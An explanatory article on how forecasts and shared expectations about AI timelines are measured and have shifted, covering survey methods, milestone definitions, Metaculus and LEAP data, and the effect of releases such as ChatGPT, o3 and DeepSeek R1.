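# How shared expectations about AI timelines form and shift

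## What are shared expectations about AI timelines, and how are they measured?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of human researchers. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders, investors and people who follow the subject only in the news all have timelines, which range from hunches to the results of months of modelling. People act on these forecasts. A student who expects machines to take over most office work within five years may well choose a different degree from one who expects it in fifty, and a legislature that believes the shorter forecast will think it has less time to write its rules.

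A group has a shared expectation about AI timelines when many of its members hold similar timelines and believe that the others do too. Newspapers usually report such an expectation as a single year. That year depends on the milestone, the respondents, the wording of the question, and the method of combining a few thousand answers into one, so it can change even when nobody's opinion does.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

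Since nobody knows when a milestone will arrive, the useful form of a timeline is a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over many possible dates. Suppose a forecaster considers only six:

| Date of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2030 | 15% | 40% |
| 2033 | 15% | 55% |
| 2040 | 15% | 70% |
| 2055 | 15% | 85% |
| 2100 | 15% | 100% |

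This forecaster's mode, the most likely date, is 2028. The median, the first date by which the chance of arrival is at least 50%, is 2033. The mean, the average of the dates weighted by their probabilities, is about 2046. All three correctly summarize the same opinion, yet they span eighteen years. Someone who hears only "most likely 2028" would probably be surprised that the forecaster sees a 75% chance that 2028 will pass without the AI arriving.

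The mean is also sensitive to the latest date in the forecast. Changing that date from 2100 to 2500 moves the mean sixty years later, to about 2106, but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If the forecaster gives any chance to "never", the mean is undefined. Forecasters therefore mostly quote medians.

Real timelines often have the same long tail. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His probability takes seven years to rise from 25% to 50%, then eleven to reach 75%. The remaining 25% is for after 2045, partly to cover the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

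### The milestones

Alexander's dates are for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and that definition matters as much as the dates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most popular milestone, but its definition is the least settled. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND define it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers using another definition, which described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the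 results, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the respondents can hardly all have had the same kind of system in mind.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, defines two milestones of its own. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that would do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

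The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. AI could reach SAR while still unable to clean a hotel room, so one person can consistently expect SAR years before HLMI. None of these milestones requires AI to be in use across the economy. Alexander forecasts that separately, giving only even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them.

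Many recent timelines start from a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model typically completes most of the short tasks and fails more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to these results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The same model's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate.

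A time horizon describes a model that already exists. To get a timeline from it, a forecaster has to extend the trend in time horizons and decide what task length counts as the milestone. Two people who accept all of METR's measurements can still make forecasts that differ by years, because one thinks a month-long task is enough and the other requires a year-long one.

### What people believe about each other

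A hundred engineers at a company could each privately expect AGI by 2032 but think their colleagues expect it in 2045, because nobody discusses the subject. A survey of their own forecasts would find perfect agreement, but they would not have a shared expectation, because each engineer believes that the others disagree. The opposite can also happen, with everyone believing that the others expect AGI in 2028 when hardly anybody does.

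Common knowledge is an even stricter condition. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose someone polls the hundred engineers and shows each of them the result in private. They all now know that the group expects 2032, but none of them knows whether the others have seen the poll. If the head of the company instead reads the result aloud to all the staff together, it becomes common knowledge, because each engineer hears it, sees the others hear it, and knows that the others see this too.

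A group median doesn't show how much people disagree, and it can even suggest agreement where there is none. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzes the survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023. The median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% chance within 20 years, but the answers ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th. The researchers were further apart on full automation of labor. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people who thought it almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain, so the median matched almost nobody's view.

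### The instruments

AI Impacts' survey is the longest record of researchers' opinion and the best source on the views of the field at large over a decade. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round: 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The project published the results of the last round only in September 2026. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, the team writes individually to every author it can reach from a list of top publication venues, keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with an agenda, pays participants, and asks almost exactly the same questions each time.

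The survey is much weaker on the people nearest to the technology. For the latest round, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The team thinks that staff of the frontier AI companies are probably underweighted, because the survey draws its names from publication venues where those companies publish less and less. That could well matter, since Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the frontier labs. The rounds are also a year or more apart, so the survey can't show whether a particular product release changed opinion. Grace sees little reason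 to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panel members answer monthly, so a shift in their forecasts is easier to date and more likely to reflect a real change of mind. However, the superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasting a technology decades ahead.

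LEAP's first results also seem to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, but they are weak evidence against those interviews. The Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found hardly more differences between them than chance would produce. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap between those companies and everyone else. The interviews are also few in number.

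Other surveys collect only forecasts that can be checked soon. The AI Digest, for example, invites people each year to predict AI progress over that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 2025 answers with what happened. The comparison shows who was too cautious or too bold about the near future, but it reveals little about the date of AGI, because someone who predicts next year's test scores perfectly can still be badly wrong about that date.

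On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can register, enter a forecast and revise it at will, and the site publishes a running aggregate. Prediction markets do something similar with bets and prices. Both show shifts in expectations within days. But forecasters are self-selected, come and go, and can usually see the aggregate before they settle on their own forecast. Part of their agreement may therefore be deference, which means adopting a forecast because of who holds it rather than the reasons for it. Everyone who follows the site can also see the aggregate and knows that other followers see it, so a platform helps create the shared expectation it records.

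Published compute-centric models, which Sarma and colleagues review, instead project a date from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing capacity that developers use to train AI. Their reasoning is explicit, so a critic can change one input and see how the date changes. But a model reflects the thinking of only its few authors, however many people quote it, and a new date may come from a corrected parameter rather than from anything that happened in the world. Sarma and colleagues also criticize the influential models for lacking independent validation.

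Statements by individuals spread fastest and are the hardest to compare. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected something one could reasonably call AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years", possibly at the lower end. He gave no probability, so if he later named 2031, nobody could tell whether he had revised his forecast. Company leaders also speak with investors, recruits and regulators listening, and may choose their words accordingly. Individuals can still be exact. Alexander published a full list of percentages after a quarrel with someone who had misread the earlier, looser remarks.

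Nearly all of these instruments collect people's own forecasts, and records of what people think *others* expect are scarce. Some come from researchers who ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, so that they can score the answers immediately instead of waiting years for the outcome. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article on one such effort, reports that this identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against real events. No instrument measures common knowledge, so observers can only infer it from how public an announcement was and who could see whom receiving it.

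### Faults that can pass for a change of mind

Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The 56-year gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, so full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

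*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the same gap in the team's 2023 survey. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, they say they don't know what causes the gap, but suggest that it seems to be a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event. Sarma and colleagues offer a different explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The definition doesn't support this, since it requires only that people *could* build such machines. Respondents may have assumed deployment anyway, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of nurses and judges, while "task" made them think of test questions.

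A reader who saw the HLMI date one year and the occupations date the next would think that researchers had shifted their forecasts by half a century. But most readers see only the HLMI date, which Adamczewski found to be far more widely reported. For the 2023 round, that date was 2047. Adamczewski's summary of the round pools both milestones, takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of averaging them as the survey team did, and arrives at 2073. The choice of average can make an even bigger difference. When respondents gave the number of years until HLMI was 50% likely, their median answer was 20 and their mean was 1,310, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

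The form of the question affects the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a probability and asks for the year, and gives the other half a number of years and asks for the probability. In 2023, the median respondent in the first half gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent in the other half gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the halves at random, so differences between the two groups of people can't explain the gap. To deal with this, it uses both forms in every round. If the bias stays constant, it doesn't affect the trend across rounds, though it still distorts the date forecast in any single round.

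A survey's forecast can shift because different people answer it, even if nobody changes their mind. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts went from inviting authors at two publication venues to inviting authors at six, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved more than it had in the previous six years. AI Impacts notes that the wider pool gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, which is reassuring but doesn't show that their timelines were similar. It also found that researchers who did their undergraduate study in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and that they expected HLMI earlier. A somewhat higher response rate from that group would have made the survey's date earlier.

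Some questions have no clear rule for deciding what would count as a "yes". Platforms try to solve this with detailed criteria, but the criteria may not match the headline. Metaculus has separate criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI, for instance, and a report that "forecasters expect AGI" by some year may be based on either. LEAP's first wave instead described three versions of the world at the end of 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the slow version, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Some people told the Institute that this had already happened by 2025, while one critic put the chance that it would happen by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

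The report misinterpreted the answers to the same question. The Institute had asked its panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for the progress made. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report incorrectly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. This panelist should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%, even though they think the chance of rapid progress is only 10%. Another panelist with the same opinion might misread the question and answer 10%, and at least one panelist later said that they had made this kind of mistake. The published 23% is therefore a blend of answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

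Outside readers spotted the problem in November 2025, and by early December the Institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree over whether progress was rapid, whereas a panel vote will give it a number to score everyone's forecasts against. It also replied that each of its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is a reasonable defense, since this was only one of 18 questions, but it was also one of the few about AI progress as a whole, which makes it a natural one to quote. If the figure rises in a later wave, panelists may now expect faster progress, or they may only expect their colleagues to use the word "rapid" more freely.

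## How far have expectations moved since 2016, and in which groups?

In 2016, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving within 45 years. In December 2024, they gave it an even chance of arriving within 18 years. Eight years had passed in between, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier. About 12 years of that shift happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus had already revised their forecasts substantially by then. Several well-known individual forecasters have changed direction twice since.

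### AI researchers

AI Impacts' four surveys give these 50% dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates and the last FAOL date are from Portfolio. The earlier FAOL dates are from Grace and colleagues, who give the 2022 HLMI forecast as 2060 instead of 2059. The difference hardly matters, because they also describe that forecast as 37 years away, which from mid-2022 is 2059 or 2060 depending on the rounding.

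The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years. It then moved about twelve years earlier in roughly fifteen months, and another five years earlier over the next fourteen months.

The big drop is unlikely to be an accident of who happened to answer. Grace and colleagues tested this using the respondents who had named years for given probabilities, and got a p-value of 0.0001. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference that large would turn up about once in ten thousand tries. The form of the question can't explain the drop either. Researchers who give probabilities for set years always produce later dates, but in 2023 even their 50% date was only 34 years away, nearer than the 37 years that both forms together had produced in 2022.

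The remaining possible explanation for the twelve-year shift is that the survey expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues report that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion is unlikely to have caused the shift. The 2024 survey used the same six venues, so this problem doesn't affect its further five-year shift. However, its response rate was 10%, down from the 15% that AI Impacts reports for 2023, which leaves more room for bias in who replied.

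The early end of the forecast moved much less than the middle. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, and a year later it was a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities, so a small minority with very short timelines can raise the combined forecast to 10% on its own, and such a minority evidently existed before 2022.

Researchers did not move closer to agreement either. The margin of error around the 2023 forecast is narrower than 2022's, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and warn against reading it as agreement. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the probability in the 2023 forecast rises from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110. The latest five-year shift is small compared with that spread of nearly eighty years.

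Forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved while the HLMI date was getting earlier. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about tasks such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. On average, the 50% dates moved one year earlier, and for eleven tasks they moved later. Most of these dates were less than a decade away, so they had less room to move earlier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Researchers may have decided that once AI can do these tasks, less work remains before it can do all the others. Or the general mood about AI may affect answers about something as broad as HLMI more than answers about a specific task like folding laundry.

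Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because AI Impacts kept every task in the questionnaire, including any that AI could arguably do already, and nobody can forecast a date that has passed. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to manage a task by 2021, anyone in 2023 who thought AI still couldn't do it had to name a later year.

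*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), however, reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. They gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, more than a decade earlier than the 2016 respondents' date. A different team ran the 2019 survey, so this is at most a hint that some researchers had begun to shorten their timelines before 2022.

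The FAOL dates have swung more widely, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. Swings of this size deserve little weight because people are so unsure about dates more than a century away, but the FAOL and HLMI dates have both moved earlier since 2022. AI Impacts also asks about four occupations. In the two later surveys that Grace and colleagues cover, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, and earlier dates only for AI researchers.

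Researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed much more than their forecasts of what would follow it. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The share who thought their own area was speeding up didn't grow from 2016 either. In 2016, 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, after the forecast date for HLMI had moved earlier.

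AI Impacts' series stops in December 2024, but a Cybernews poll from October 2026 gives some idea of opinion since then. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, so about two thirds placed it no later than 2031. But the poll's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than HLMI, and its sample is tiny, so the gap between 2031 and 2042 doesn't show that expectations moved by another eleven years.

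### Metaculus users

Metaculus users forecast two versions of AGI. For the weak version, a single system must pass a handful of tests that a typical college graduate would find easy, and be able to explain what it is doing. The tests include solving the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. An AI could meet these requirements and put hardly anyone out of work, so a Metaculus date for weak AGI and an HLMI date are for very different events.

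The community's median for weak AGI has jumped about:

| When | Median date for weak AGI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the first, fourth and last of these medians. In 2020 the Metaculus community moved its forecast 18 years earlier within months, then moved it back by 15 years. The median began a lasting fall in early 2022, around the time Google announced its language model PaLM. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the median had fallen 14 of the roughly 17 years between October 2042 and January 2026.

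Metaculus also has a rare record of what forecasters thought other forecasters would expect. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first ...* (2020), 81 users predicted what AGI date the platform's best forecasters would give on that day. The users' median was May 2035, and the middle half of their forecast ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The top forecasters' date was June 2030, earlier than that whole range. Some of the 81 may never have updated their 2020 guesses, which would make the community look more surprised than it was. Even so, five months before ChatGPT's release, the best forecasters had moved further than the other users expected.

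The strong version of AGI also requires a system to pass for a human in conversation (a Turing test), show robotic skills, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. The median forecast for it was 2040 at the end of October 2022. An undated Longterm Wiki summary puts the median at mid-2030, with the middle half of the forecast between 2026 and 2039. The summary probably dates from 2025, because it treats GPT-4o and o3 as the systems closest to passing. If so, the median came forward by about ten years in under three years. The community's AGI forecast then moved back toward later dates during 2025.

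### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has twice asked the same members how much AI will matter by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

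The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average ratings of those who answered both times, among them 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April and May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A fifth of a level is a modest change. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier rating, and slightly more moved up by more than one level (15%) than moved down by more than one (11%). The shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice had changed by the spring from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%).

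The repeated question was about impact by a fixed year, so it measures timelines only indirectly, despite the title of the Institute's article. Someone might raise their rating for 2040 because they now expect AGI sooner, or because they expect it to have a greater impact once it arrives, even if their expected date hasn't changed.

In the spring of 2026, the Institute also asked the panel for AGI dates, which provide a baseline for later comparisons. It defined AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the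 median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 should be quoted with its condition, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% roughly in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. This estimate is only approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

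Panelists made bolder forecasts about the near future of METR's time horizons. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. When the survey opened, the record at that success rate was an hour and a half. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

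### Individual forecasters

Some people have published AGI forecasts often enough to show how their views have changed. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier, although the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu moved his later. The trend reversed in 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who forecast for the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, was nearly alone in moving earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in this group who revised their forecast, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved it earlier.

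This pattern is only approximate. The forecasters define AGI in different ways, and some have changed their own definition between forecasts. One may mean a superhuman programmer and another a system that can do 99% of remote work. Their uncertainty ranges also differ in width, which makes them hard to compare. The comparison leaves out people who never revise their forecasts or who revise them without announcing it. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, so their two reversals are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

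The size of each revision is therefore doubtful, but its direction is probably right, because people usually know whether their new date is earlier than their old one. The directions also reveal a weakness in the LEAP comparison, whose two measurements date from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. If panelists lost confidence in the autumn and regained it by April, the two ratings would show only the net change, which could be a small rise even if confidence had fallen and recovered sharply in between.

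### Who moved first, and who hardly moved

Metaculus users shortened their timelines before AI researchers did. AI Impacts ran its second survey of researchers between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and Metaculus recorded its top forecasters' date on 1 July. Metaculus users had just taken more than a decade off their forecast, while the researchers' forecast was still within two years of their 2016 one. The researchers' shift appeared only in the October 2023 survey. Metaculus users were forecasting weak AGI, which is much easier to reach than the researchers' milestone, HLMI, so we can compare how much each group's forecast changed but not the dates themselves.

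Metaculus users may not have had better foresight. They had made a similarly large shift in 2020 and then reversed most of it, and a group that makes large shifts this often will sometimes be early by luck.

Their expectations also moved furthest. Between early 2020 and mid-2023, their expected wait for weak AGI fell from 30 years to less than three, or by about 90%. Researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell by 60% over eight years. Some of the difference comes from the milestones, since weak AGI consists of a few narrow tests and one new model can bring several of them within reach at once.

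Superforecasters used to be more skeptical than experts about AI progress, but they now expect some milestones sooner. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave lower estimates than the experts on most questions, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters saw about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, and expected AI to complete long software tasks two years sooner. They still rated AI's impact lower, but that gap had narrowed over nine months from 0.36 of a level to 0.17.

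It is harder to say how fast experts' expectations have moved, because the two main surveys disagree about what those expectations are. In December 2024, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Sixteen months later, LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050 at the earliest, even though their milestone excludes physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people. Answers to LEAP's own repeated question suggest that experts' timelines have, if anything, shortened, but reading the two surveys as a sequence would suggest that they lengthened by eight years or more.

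The methods differ enough to produce such a gap. AI Impacts averages probabilities, which gives weight to people who are nearly sure that HLMI is close, while LEAP reports the median panelist. LEAP's question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after the first system qualifies. Its experts include economists and policy specialists as well as people who build AI. Changes within each series are therefore a much safer guide to how expectations have moved than differences between the two.

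The public's expectations have hardly changed, at least in the nine months that LEAP covers, and they were lower than the experts' to begin with. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. On the impact scale, the public's expectations rose by 0.07 of a level, about a third as much as the experts', so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.68 of a level to 0.81.

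## Why do some product releases move expectations and others not?

A product release can show that AI is able to do something new, or it can draw attention to something AI could already do. ChatGPT was hardly more capable than models that developers had been using for months, yet it had about 100 million users within two months. OpenAI's o3 model set a surprising record almost four months before the public could try it. New abilities mostly change the expectations of people who already follow AI research, while attention changes everyone else's. The reaction also depends on what people had expected of the product and, for some abilities, on whether they are reliable enough to use.

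### An old model in a chat window

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that those models scored about as well as ChatGPT on standard benchmarks. ChatGPT added some training on conversations, a chat page and free access for anyone.

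Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to matter much. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January 2023. By then, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red" and Microsoft had announced a deal worth up to $10 billion.

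Metaculus users reacted much less to ChatGPT, because most of their shift had come earlier in the year. On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022) noted in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the platform's AGI date had dropped to 2036, and attributed this to recent research papers. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, recorded the date falling further, to November 2032 on 19 April and January 2029 on 19 June. On 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's release, it was 30 October 2027. The post doesn't name the Metaculus question, but the dates fit the one on weak AGI. The median for that question was still in 2028 at the end of October, so ChatGPT's first nine days can have moved it by fourteen months at most. It had moved about seven years between April and June, when there was no famous product to try.

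New forecasters may have caused some of the spring drop. A commenter on Leong's post counted 354 forecasters on the question, up from 284 a month before, and people who join a question after reading alarming papers probably have shorter timelines than those already forecasting on it.

Nine days may also be too short to measure ChatGPT's effect on forecasts. The median on Metaculus' stricter AGI question was 2040 in October 2022, and The Decoder reports that it was October 2031 after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. The median therefore moved eight or nine years earlier over a period that included both releases, so we can't separate the effect of one from the other. The same is true of the large shift in AI researchers' forecasts between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. But the median on the stricter question had already moved from mid-2057 to 2040 in the months before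 either release.

For people outside the field, the important change was being able to try the systems themselves. In the discussion under Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), an anonymous commenter pointed out that news about AGI used to have the same breathless tone as crypto scams. Outsiders had to use a working system like GPT-4 to tell it apart from IBM's Watson, which the commenter considered a failure. On this account, people had some reason to ignore GPT-3.5 while only developers had access, because similar reports had often been wrong.

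Memory probably added to the effect. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common or likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, most people thought that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. Someone who has watched ChatGPT write a decent cover letter will remember it more easily than a table of benchmark scores when asked how soon machines will do office work. We can't tell from the ChatGPT episode how strong this effect was, because the memorable chats also gave newcomers real information.

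### New ability that few people could use

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning model", meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and had been very hard for language models. A version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. OpenAI's earlier GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", a remark that Willison (2024) posted the same day.

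The public got o3 only on 16 April 2025, and in a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, but people who followed AI research changed their expectations before then. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, was among those who got excited. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines swept the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, both inside and outside the companies. A trusted test shifted this audience's expectations, as using a chatbot had shifted the public's two years before.

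The scores were accurate but didn't show how far the method could go. The record on ARC-AGI-1 had cost about $4,500 in computation per question. According to Wiblin, more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips in the world to keep multiplying that time. Many people had also hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would make models better at messier jobs such as booking a flight. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening, and timelines lengthened. Metaculus' date for strong AGI went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 by the following January. But within a year of the ARC-AGI-1 record, OpenAI could match it for $11 a question, which weakened the case for longer timelines.

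### A week between release and reaction

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. People already knew reasoning models existed, since o1 had been out for four months and o3's results for one. R1 showed that a company outside the small group of American leaders could build one, sell it cheaply and let people run it on their own machines. Specialists saw this at once. In *AI #100*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) was already using R1 as a first choice that week, and thought it at least "non-crazy" to call its release the most important event of 20 January, the day of a US presidential inauguration.

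The stock market fell on 27 January, a week after R1's release. Investors could have read the announcement and tried the model on any day in between, which suggests that they were reacting to the attention R1 was getting as much as to the model. They may also have needed a few days to work out how a cheap reasoning model would affect chipmakers' profits. In either case, the fall was not a forecast about AGI, because cheaper AI could bring AGI sooner while reducing the value of companies that sell the expensive equipment. The o3 announcement had also just shortened many timelines, so it is hard to tell how much R1 moved them by itself.

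### Reddit posts around 35 releases

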